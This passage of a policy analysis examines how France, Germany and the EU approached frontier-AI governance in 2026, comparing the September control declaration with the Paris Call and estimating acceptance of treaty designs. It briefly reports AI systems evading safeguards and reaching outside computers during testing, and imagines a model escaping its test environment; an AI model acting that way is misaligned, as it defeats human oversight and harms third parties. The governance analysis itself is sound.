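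After the American vice-president, JD Vance, criticised excessive rules at the summit, Macron replied that AI needed rules to move forward. But the summit's statement contained no rule that a developer could break. This helped France get China and India to sign, and it also made the signatures weak evidence of what rules any government would accept.

### Standards and access at Evian

France held the 2026 presidency of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies. The G7 summit at Evian in June began about six weeks of international meetings on AI. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) lists it with the first session of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to all 193 member states, and a Chinese AI conference. Evian was the narrowest of these forums, and European leaders could speak there directly to the American president and the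 heads of the leading American developers.

Speaking there on 17 June, Macron urged democracies to work together on regulating advanced AI and urged the United States to share its most advanced models, according to SecurityWeek's *French President Urges US to Share Cutting-Edge AI*. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called for an international forum where countries could draw up safeguards.

At a closed lunch that day, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind asked the leaders to support an American-led effort to set shared rules for AI. Quartz (2026), citing unnamed people familiar with the discussion, reports that Amodei wanted coordinated limits on chip exports to China and a common framework for controlling access to the most powerful models.

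Macron's two requests were compatible in principle, since governments could agree on standards for testing models and then let every country that meets them use the results. In practice they gave France different interests. A country that sets strict conditions on models may receive them later or not at all, so a government that wants access has a reason not to antagonise the supplier. As in Geneva, France had reason to look for rules that Washington could accept, but at Evian it also wanted access from Washington in return.

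### The September declaration

In a speech on 16 September 2026, von der Leyen called for Europe to "pace the frontier" and supported slowing down the development of frontier AI. Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk had made similar calls shortly before. Five days after the speech, she signed an international declaration that contained no call to slow down.

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the declaration in New York during the UN General Assembly. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) contains the full text. The signatories cited recent cases in which AI systems had evaded safeguards during testing and gained access to outside computers, and insisted that AI must remain under human control.

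They called on companies to develop safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and to give qualified evaluators the access they need. They called on governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

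It is unclear who would make the testing mandatory. No signatory promised a law, and a company can drop a testing requirement it sets for itself.

The passage on thresholds is the most ambitious. States could build a capability limit on it, because a model's abilities alone would trigger an international response, even if nobody had misused it. But the response in the declaration is a meeting, at which states might stop the developer, ask for more tests or decide nothing. The signatories also asked governments only to explore such an institution. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the declaration is not binding, creates no agency and specifies no thresholds.

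Stubb told Politico he would prefer a body inside the UN similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, according to the Greek outlet Enikos' *AI*. But he wanted to leave the question open so that nobody would reject the idea just because of its link to the UN. Støre hoped the G7 and the G20, a larger group of major economies that Britain will chair in 2027, would take up the subject. An agency with inspectors would need a treaty, while the G7 and the G20 normally issue communiqués.

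Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries had signed at the launch, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). They included Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, and the leaders of seven other EU members: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands and Spain. Von der Leyen signed as president of the Commission. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* therefore counts the EU among the supporters. This slightly overstates the EU's support, since her signature did not commit the 19 member states whose leaders had not signed.

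DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* notes that France, Italy and Poland were absent and concludes that European support was divided. A government's position on autonomous weapons was a poor guide to whether it signed the September declaration. Austria and Belgium, which led the call for a weapons treaty, did not sign. Estonia and Latvia, which had abstained on the 2024 weapons resolution, signed, as did Türkiye, which opposed a binding instrument in Geneva. Some leaders may not have signed simply because they missed the chance that others had on the day.

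France also raised the subject that week at the UN Security Council, which held a meeting on AI on 23 September at France's request. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said that governments should strengthen safeguards "without delay" and organise the global governance of AI, according to the French news site ChannelNews (2026). At the same meeting, Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every member could support, such as a ban on using AI to design biological weapons, and adding systems to verify that states keep their commitments. Within days of the Finnish-Norwegian declaration, Macron called for an international organisation for AI.

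The Commission was less consistent. On 9 October its head of technology policy, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters that the AI Act was sufficient for the risks of rogue AI systems, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), although von der Leyen had recently asked the UN to explore an institution for much the same risks. Virkkunen may have meant that the EU needed no further law, which would be compatible with wanting an international body. But the incidents that prompted the declaration happened during testing, which is mostly outside the Act's scope. Around 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, did not think voluntary commitments were enough. On 13 October they asked for an international body to set containment standards, and for developers to keep frontier models disconnected from outside networks at first.

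### The Paris Call

On 9 November Macron brought about 50 people together in Paris and by video, including heads of government, AI executives and researchers. The meeting ended with a declaration, which the Élysée, the French president's office, published as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories reported agreeing on the need for a clear and predictable regulatory framework, rapid results on matters such as incident reporting and verification, and rigorous standards for evaluating models. They also made three groups of commitments.

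Under the first, governments, developers and researchers will set up a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, using existing frameworks where they can. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), a Paraguayan report of the French communiqué, the evaluations will focus particularly on cyberattacks, on nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical dangers, and on scenarios in which people lose control of a system. The signatories will also publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository.

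Under the second group, they will improve early warnings and reports of serious incidents, and will study a specific mechanism for international cooperation. Governments will open confidential channels for whistleblowers to report systemic risks. The third group divides responsibility between developers and governments. Developers promise to inform the public about their models' capabilities and known risks, make it easier for independent experts to evaluate the models, strengthen internal oversight and create ways to interrupt the models' operation. Governments promise to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.

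Six countries signed at first: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Four research and civil society organisations also signed, as did ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı* (2026), from the Turkish broadcaster NTV, gives the full list, citing the Canadian prime minister's office. Neither Germany nor any EU institution, including the Commission, was on the list.

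The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, also notes the absence of China, Google and Meta. Britain and Japan took part but were not among the first signatories of the call, which remained open to others. According to Libnanews (2026), the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted to develop standards through the G20, and Japan's Sanae Takaichi stressed that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models.

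In Paris, companies made their own promises in front of the governments that regulate them, which the French government could fairly claim was new. The September declaration had consisted of political leaders telling companies what to do. Mistral, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft can no longer easily argue that outside testing or a means of shutting models down is unreasonable. But the AI Act already covers testing and incident reporting in the EU. For these companies, the call therefore adds most outside the EU, and through the public repository and the means of interruption, which the Act's article on models with systemic risk does not mention.

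The French safety group CeSIA complained that the call had no means of enforcement. Stanciuc reports that it sets no shared limits on risk, and Libnanews found neither a timetable nor sanctions in the French communiqué. In a post reproduced in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026), Macron wrote that everyone's commitment would guarantee safety. A company that breaks its promise would therefore face criticism, and in the EU perhaps more attention from regulators, but no penalty under the call itself.

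### The two texts side by side

| Subject | Declaration of 21 September | Paris Call of 9 November |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | "Mandatory" testing before deployment, and enough access for independent evaluators | A common framework for evaluation, easier access for independent experts, and a public repository of results |
| Incident reporting | Governments and regional organisations share reports of serious safety incidents | Signatories improve warnings and reports, and governments protect whistleblowers |
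| Shutdown | A general demand for human control, with no specific duty | Developers create ways to interrupt their models |
| International body | UN members explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states at capability thresholds | Signatories study a mechanism for cooperation |
| Responsibility for harm | Not covered | Governments clarify liability for large-scale harm |
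| Legal force | None | None |
| Limit on training | None | None |

The Paris Call gives companies and governments more practical next steps, while the September declaration proposes a more ambitious international institution. The September declaration sounds stricter on evaluation because it uses the word "mandatory", but neither text makes anyone responsible for enforcement.

An unreleased model might escape from its developer's test environment and break into another company's servers. If that happened and everyone followed the September declaration, independent evaluators would have access to the model, and governments would share a report of the incident. If an international institution existed and the model had crossed one of its thresholds, states would meet to discuss it. Under the Paris Call, the developer would be able to interrupt the model, would report the incident and would tell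 the public about the risk. It would probably shut the model down during the incident. But under both texts it could switch the model back on the next day, continue training it and release it after more tests.

Requiring developers to be able to shut down a model is useful for this reason, but it is not itself a limit, because they would not have agreed on when they must shut it down.

All seven entries in the table are voluntary statements, the first category in the ladder of commitments. Some of their content could later become procedural duties in national law or a treaty. Incident reporting is probably the easiest to convert, because governments and companies already have experience with it under the AI Act. Capability thresholds would be much harder, because states would have to choose the tests, agree on a threshold score and let someone check the results.

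### Why did France not sign in September?

France may have disliked the content of the September declaration, or it may have wanted to lead its own initiative. ChannelNews thought the second explanation more likely and noted that not signing did not necessarily mean opposition in principle.

The timing supports this. France had already arranged the Security Council meeting for two days after the declaration, and within seven weeks it had its own text. That text lists the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" among the efforts that prepared the way for it. France would have had little reason to credit the September declaration if it had objected to it. The Paris Call's five other initial signatories had also all signed in September, so France was evidently not organizing opposition to the declaration.

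Macron had used the same approach before. In November 2018 he launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, a non-binding text for governments and companies. That launch also coincided with the Paris Peace Forum, an annual conference on international cooperation. Macron could hardly have presented France as the organiser of the response to frontier AI if he had been one name on a Finnish and Norwegian list in September.

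The content of France's own version gives some support to the other explanation, that France was reluctant about the September text, because it leaves out the most demanding parts to some extent. In ABC Color's summary, the French version has a cooperation mechanism to be studied, whereas the September text had an institution that could enable verification. The summary also includes no counterpart to the meetings of states at capability thresholds. France also had to consider Mistral, which was one of the signatories.

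But France had itself asked for an international organisation shortly after the September declaration, so the idea of an institution was probably not what kept Macron from signing. There are at least two other explanations for what the Paris Call left out. Ten companies had to agree to it on the day it appeared, and they had less reason than governments to support a body that could check up on them. France may also have hoped to bring in the United States, whose treasury secretary attended and which was unlikely to accept a new UN institution.

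Germany's absence from the Paris list in November suggests that we should not infer too much from a missing signature. Merz had just signed the declaration with the more ambitious institution, so Germany's absence is weak evidence of reluctance to control frontier AI, and the same caution applies to France's absence in September. Some signatures probably depended on invitations, timing and who was hosting. However, the September declaration stayed open, so France could easily have removed much of the doubt by adding its name.

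On balance, France more likely stayed out because it wanted to lead than because it objected to the text. It might still reject a stricter one. Neither declaration asked France to restrain a French company, so its decisions about signing them are weak evidence of how it would respond to one that did.

Macron and Merz did sign an AI text together that autumn, but on a different subject. The Élysée's *Paris call for European technological and industrial leaders* (2026) appeared on 2 December, after a summit in Paris. According to Dagens PS's *Kristersson och Ericssons vd skrev under AI-upprop i Paris*, Stubb, the Dutch, Swedish and Croatian prime ministers, and the heads of eight large companies also signed. HotNews.ro's *„Urgența” situației cu care se confruntă europenii* reports that Macron said Europeans had no choice but to accelerate and could win the race. Von der Leyen, who in September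 had wanted to pace frontier AI development, said that the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technology over the past year, and that European investment should go where dependence was most dangerous.

In one of the projects, Mistral and ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, would build European computing capacity for state-of-the-art AI models. The French presidency estimates that the projects together could add as much as €150 billion a year to European GDP once they are completed between 2030 and 2035, though Dagens PS notes that the presidency has not explained the calculation.

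Governments can support safety tests and still want European companies to catch up. A European frontier model could undergo the evaluations in the Paris Call like any other, and home-grown models would make France and Germany less dependent on American permission. But a limit on training would be harder to reconcile with the December projects. If the threshold were above anything Mistral could build, the limit would do France little harm and might help Mistral by holding back its American competitors. If it were lower, Macron and Merz would have to stop a project they had just endorsed.

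## How much can the weapons record predict about frontier AI?

France and Germany's conduct in Geneva is fairly good evidence of how they would treat limits on military AI. It is weaker evidence of whether they would join a treaty of procedural duties, and poor evidence of whether they would accept a capability limit on commercial models. A government deciding on such a limit would have different things to lose, face different rivals and, inside the EU, vote under different rules.

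### Arms control as a precedent

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Scharre and Lamberth reviewed attempts to restrict weapons, from ancient prohibitions on poison to the ban on cluster munitions, and asked why some had worked. They count an agreement as a success only if states actually showed restraint. They argue that success depends on how much states want a restriction and whether it is feasible. States want it more if a weapon seems cruel, indiscriminate or destabilising, and less if it is useful in war. A restriction is feasible if the rule is clear, states can keep to it, others can see whether they do, and few states need to agree.

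Scharre and Lamberth consider military value the most important of these factors. Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, whose models they build on, largely agree. The French and German record fits this view, since both governments gave up mines and cluster munitions, which they hardly needed, but rejected the nuclear ban.

Scharre and Lamberth also found that an agreement's legal status has little or no effect on whether it succeeds. States used gas in the First World War despite a binding treaty, while members of the Australia Group follow informal export controls meant to stop the spread of chemical and biological weapons. Scharre and Lamberth think fear of retaliation restrains states more than law does. If they are right, a government can prefer a declaration and still mean to keep its word, so France's choice in 2017 is a weak sign of how much restraint it would have shown. But they studied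 whether restraint lasted, and a government deciding whether to sign also considers its courts, allies and industry.

It is less clear how well these lessons apply to AI, which Scharre and Lamberth compare to electricity. By that comparison, a promise to use no AI in war would be like nineteenth-century states promising to use nothing from the industrial revolution. They still think states can restrict particular military uses, as earlier governments restricted exploding bullets without restricting chemistry. A year later, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre 2023), they again proposed steps that could make such agreements more likely.

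This is more encouraging for rules on autonomous weapons than for limits on frontier models. A capability limit would restrict the general technology to prevent some of its uses, and Scharre and Lamberth doubt that anyone could "bottle up" AI because it is so widely available. But they were writing about AI as a whole. Only a few companies build frontier models, and they need large numbers of scarce chips, so far fewer actors would have to comply.

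Matthijs Maas's *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* (2019) compared military AI with nuclear weapons. He found that established norms can slow the spread of a technology and that organised communities of experts can help bring about arms control. France and Germany twice proposed an expert body for the CCW, but the parties never created one. Maas also warned that many military AI systems would remain prone to "normal accidents", failures that arise from the ordinary workings of a complex system, and that assurances of meaningful human control were therefore largely inadequate. Human control is the principle European governments agree on most easily. If his warning also holds for frontier models, procedural duties would protect people less than their supporters hope. That would strengthen the case for capability limits, which governments find hardest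 to accept.

The best precedents for a capability limit are probably outside the CCW, which has no inspections. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts over a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements, but only two major non-nuclear ones since the Second World War: the Chemical Weapons Convention and the treaty on conventional forces in Europe. It focuses on AI development that needs very large numbers of specialised chips, because rules on this look relatively easy to verify.

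*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) says that inspectors might need site visits, access to code and data centres, and perhaps hardware that alerts an international authority to unauthorised code. It also notes that international institutions have often given permanent seats to powerful or technologically advanced countries. France has such a seat on the UN Security Council and would probably care a lot about who got one in an AI agency.

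*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) is more pessimistic about military AI because the technology is widely available and has many uses, clear lines are hard to draw, and compliance is hard to check. It adds that one state's defection can lead others to defect. Monitoring chips avoids part of this problem, but it would stop working if developers could reach the same capabilities with hardware too ordinary to track.

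Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil rights organisation, opposes seeking a treaty at all. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that a global agreement would take years while companies carried on as before, and that the EU and the American government could act now by enforcing existing laws and making developers liable. The Geneva talks support him on timing, since twelve years after the first meeting governments had still not agreed to negotiate binding rules. But a treaty could reach a model that a company trains and uses only in another country, which European enforcement cannot easily do.

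### Where frontier AI differs from autonomous weapons

The table shows how each difference is likely to change European acceptance compared with Geneva. It separates procedural duties from capability limits because the same difference can raise acceptance of one and lower acceptance of the other.

| What differs from Geneva | Binding procedural duties | Capability limit |
|---|---|---|
| Most use is commercial | More likely | More likely, if armed forces are exempt |
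| The EU can often decide by majority | More likely | More likely, if armed forces are exempt |
| Foreign companies would bear most of the cost at first | More likely | More likely, while European developers are far below the threshold |
| Rivals may not be bound | About the same | Much less likely |
| Inspectors could measure chips and computation | About the same | Somewhat more likely |
| Europe depends on foreign models and chips | Slightly less likely | Less likely, unless the limit also holds back the leaders |

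Most limits on frontier AI would fall on companies rather than armed forces. That distinction mattered a great deal in the AI Act, which exempts purely military systems. It will matter less if governments come to see frontier models as military assets. In her September speech, von der Leyen included defence among the uses she wanted for AI and said that Europe needed its own AI capabilities, particularly to protect national security (Help Net Security, *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers*, 2026).

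For civilian AI, France would lack the veto it has in the CCW. The subject falls largely under EU law, and the Council can normally approve an international agreement by the same majority it needs to pass a law on that subject. The other member states could therefore outvote France on a treaty about testing commercial models, but not on one that covered its armed forces.

American companies would have to do most of the testing and reporting under a procedural treaty, as they do under the AI Act. They and their Chinese rivals would also reach a capability limit first. Von der Leyen's view is that Europe can benefit from AI without building frontier models. Soares and Jahangir call this a major shift from 2025, when the Commission considered European AI essential to the continent's independence. A government that agrees with her has little to lose from a limit. But Nicole Lemke, a researcher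 at the think tank interface, told them that expertise at the frontier compounds, and that Europe needs enough technical depth in models and hardware to keep an advantage in using AI. If she is right, a limit that stopped European developers would harm Europe more than their present market share suggests.

France and Germany expect far more from frontier AI than they did from cluster munitions, so their acceptance of a capability limit would probably depend on whether the United States and China joined. In September 2026 the prospects of that were poor. Business Standard's *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026) notes that von der Leyen's support for a slowdown put her at odds with President Trump. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reports that Trump vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry,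 and that American and Chinese officials discussed only a channel for communicating about their concerns. Procedural duties depend less on rivals' participation, and the EU imposed them without waiting for other countries.

**Definition and verification.** An inspector may not be able to tell whether a drone is autonomous, because a software update can let the same machine choose its own targets. Large training runs are harder to hide because they need so many chips and so much electricity, and the AI Act already uses a computation threshold. But Scharre and Lamberth argue that rules on new technologies are more likely to last if they address the intent behind a weapon instead of technical details that may change. The amount of computation used in training is one such detail. Some governments may also like a limit on computation less because it would bring in foreign inspectors.

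**Fear of dependence** played little part in the weapons talks, since France has its own large arms industry. In December 2026 Macron said that Europe had to be in the AI race if it did not want to be a consumer of American or Chinese products, according to Alliancy's *Emmanuel Macron presse les entreprises d'adopter l'IA… sans cesser d'embaucher des juniors* (2026). He admitted that progress was very difficult without the chipmakers TSMC and Nvidia. A year earlier, Yoshua Bengio and researchers from several European institutes had warned that countries without their own frontier models, or the hardware to train them, would have to choose "between dependence and weakness". They wanted middle-sized economies to pool computing power, data and talent, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025).

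A government with this fear will resist any limit that preserves the American and Chinese lead, but it may welcome one that stops the leaders from moving further ahead. In September, Macron proposed an international organisation for AI to reduce the risk that a few companies or countries would control the most powerful models, according to the Bulgarian news site Taralej. The same concern could lead France to support one capability limit and reject another, depending on whom each held back.

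### A worked update with invented numbers

Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability given new evidence, can show how much the 2017 proposal should change our view of France. The probabilities in this example are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

Suppose that, before learning that France proposed a declaration, we put the chance that it would accept a given binding limit at 40 percent. France might have proposed a declaration even if it was willing to accept the limit, for example because it expected other states to block a treaty. Suppose the chance that it would propose one was 60 percent if it was willing and 90 percent if it was not.

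Now imagine 100 cases. France is willing in 40 of them and proposes a declaration in 24 of those. It is unwilling in the other 60 and proposes a declaration in 54. That makes 78 proposals, 24 of them from a willing France:

(0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.9) = 0.24 / 0.78 ≈ 0.31

The estimate falls from 40 percent to about 31 percent. The fall is modest because a declaration was a likely choice either way. Other inputs give quite different answers:

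| Starting estimate | Chance that a willing France proposes a declaration | Chance that an unwilling France does | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.9 | 14% |
| 40% | 0.6 | 0.9 | 31% |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.9 | 50% |
| 40% | 0.3 | 0.9 | 18% |
| 40% | 0.8 | 0.9 | 37% |
| 40% | 0.6 | 0.5 | 44% |

In the last row, the proposal makes France look slightly more willing, because an unwilling government does not have to propose anything. The United States and Russia opposed even a political declaration in 2017. If an unwilling France would have been as likely to join them as to write a paper with Germany, the paper is weak evidence that France was willing.

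France's 2018 statement that a treaty was not desirable is stronger evidence. Suppose that, after proposing a declaration, France had a 20 percent chance of saying this if it was willing and a 60 percent chance if it was unwilling. The estimate would then fall from 31 percent to 13 percent. France's later interest in a partly binding instrument would raise it again.

Repeating the first calculation for every declaration France has supported would be a mistake. France and Germany defended their proposal again in 2018, endorsed the guiding principles with other ministers in 2019, and later backed declarations on military AI and explosive weapons. If we gave five such texts the same weight as the first, the estimate would fall to 23 percent after two, 16 percent after three and 8 percent after five.

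But France's later decisions depended on its first. Once it had argued for a declaration on autonomous weapons, it would probably have continued to support similar texts whether or not it was willing to accept a treaty, if only to avoid contradicting itself. If we account for this by setting the probability of its supporting each later text at 0.95 if it was willing and 0.97 if it was not, all five declarations together bring the estimate down to 29 percent, barely below the 31 percent we had after the first.

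The 2023 Franco-German-Italian paper on foundation models is somewhat more independent evidence, because it concerned a different subject in a different forum. But Macron was president in both years, and if the paper counts, so should France's later approval of the AI Act, which is evidence in the other direction.

The example leaves out the inference from weapons to AI. Even if France would accept a limit on commercial AI models, it might still have opposed a weapons treaty, for instance to protect its armed forces. The two probabilities should therefore be close together for a limit on commercial models, as in the row with 0.8 and 0.9. With those values, the 2017 proposal lowers the estimate by about three percentage points.

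### Predictions for five designs

The predictions below are judgments based on the whole record, including the AI Act and the texts of 2026. They do not come from the formula. Each assumes that the scheme or treaty already exists and is open to European governments.

Accepting the voluntary scheme means joining it, while a treaty counts as accepted if the EU, France or Germany completes ratification within five years. Where the EU treats the subject as its own responsibility, France or Germany accepts a treaty by voting in the Council for the EU to join. The three capability limits use a threshold that a European developer could expect to reach within a few years, because Europe would give up almost nothing by accepting a limit far beyond its reach.

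| Design | France accepts | Germany accepts | The EU accepts | Confidence in these estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary evaluation scheme | 95% | 90% | 90% | High |
| Treaty of procedural duties for civilian models | 70% | 85% | 80% | Medium |
| Verified capability limit that binds the United States and China, with military systems exempt | 60% | 75% | 70% | Low |
| The same limit with military systems included | 25% | 55% | 10% | Low for Germany, medium for the others |
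| Capability limit on Europe alone | Under 5% | Under 5% | Under 5% | High |

France launched the Paris Call, and Merz and von der Leyen signed the September declaration, so all three have already accepted something close to a voluntary evaluation scheme. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments as signatories of the Paris text, including Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, but not Germany or the EU. The EU's absence is probably not a sign of reluctance, since the list of participants in the talks included no official EU representatives, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. The main reason for doubt is that Germany or the Commission might decide the AI Act's evaluations are enough.

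Under a **treaty of procedural duties**, the EU would promise other countries roughly what its own law already requires. The EU signed the Council of Europe's convention under similar conditions, on the day it opened for signature. Germany has recently been more willing than France to say it would join negotiations on binding rules, and its chancellor has called for mandatory testing.

France's figure is lower because it opposed a weapons treaty that, under France's own definition, would have required it to give up almost nothing. The nearest equivalent for AI is a procedural treaty. But the Paris text contains some signs that France has become more open to limits. The signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise across a model's life. Developers also promise shutdown mechanisms that work during training and internal use, which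 the AI Act largely does not cover. None of this is legally binding. In the same week, Macron called for a ban on AI that poses a risk to children (Journal du Net, *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants*, 2026), so he evidently does not object to all prohibitions.

A **verified capability limit that bound the United States and China** would stop the leading developers first and give European ones time to catch up. Countries would also find it hard to stay outside if Washington helped enforce the limit, because it could threaten their supply of chips, and Macron has admitted how much France needs them. Germany has accepted burdensome limits before, on both nuclear weapons and conventional forces, when the other side was also bound. The EU could probably ratify the civilian limit despite French opposition if no more than two other governments also opposed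 it.

The case against French acceptance is that France stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty for 24 years. If an AI treaty let American and Chinese companies keep models that nobody else could build, France would probably object to the privilege. The 60 percent estimate is for a treaty that sets the same ceiling for everyone. Confidence in it is low because no government has yet had to decide on such a treaty.

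France would be much less likely to accept the **same limit with military systems included**. Its defence of the AI Act's military exclusion and its 2025 vote on nuclear command systems both suggest this. Inspectors would need some access to computers used by its armed forces and intelligence services, possibly including those that support its nuclear deterrent. Germany would have less reason to object. It has no nuclear deterrent to protect, it admitted inspectors to its military bases under the conventional forces treaty, and American participation would remove its usual worry about NATO. But it is closer to France on defence than it used to be, and it might not want to sign without France.

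The EU could not make this promise for its members' armed forces, so the estimate for the EU is the chance of a common position in favour of the treaty. All 27 governments would have to agree to that, so the chance must be lower than France's.

A **limit on Europe alone** would require European companies to stop while their competitors continued. It would conflict with the computing projects that Macron and Merz endorsed in December, and the landmine withdrawals show that governments may abandon a one-sided limit once it becomes burdensome. The estimate does not apply to rules that keep dangerous models off the European market, because those rules would affect American and European developers equally.

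These estimates rest only partly on the Geneva talks. Leaving them out would raise the estimate for France from 70 to about 80 percent for the procedural treaty, and from 25 to about 40 percent for the limit that includes military systems. The other estimates for France would change by at most three points. Germany's would also change little, because its record in Geneva was more mixed.

The observations below would show that the predictions, or the reasons for them, were wrong:

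| Design | France | Germany | The EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary evaluation scheme | It leaves the Paris Call and joins nothing similar | It stays out of a scheme that France and Britain both use | The Commission refuses to take part because it considers the AI Act sufficient |
| Treaty of procedural duties | It asks for a declaration instead, although the treaty adds little to the AI Act | It votes against joining | The Council has not approved ratification within five years |
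| Verified limit, military systems exempt | It refuses after the United States and China have ratified | It refuses to let inspectors into commercial data centres | Enough governments oppose the treaty to block it in the Council |
| Verified limit, military systems included | It lets inspectors into military computing sites | It demands a military exemption, alone or with France | All 27 governments support the treaty |
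| Limit on Europe alone | It votes to stop Mistral at a threshold that American companies may pass | It votes for the same law | The Commission proposes such a law and the Council adopts it |

One unexpected outcome would not refute an estimate of 70 percent, since events with a 30 percent chance happen fairly often. But if France rejected a treaty that only repeated the AI Act, the estimates for France on every other treaty in the table should fall. It would have refused an obligation that required it to give up almost nothing, as it did in 2018, and this time neither an unclear definition nor the needs of its armed forces could explain the refusal.
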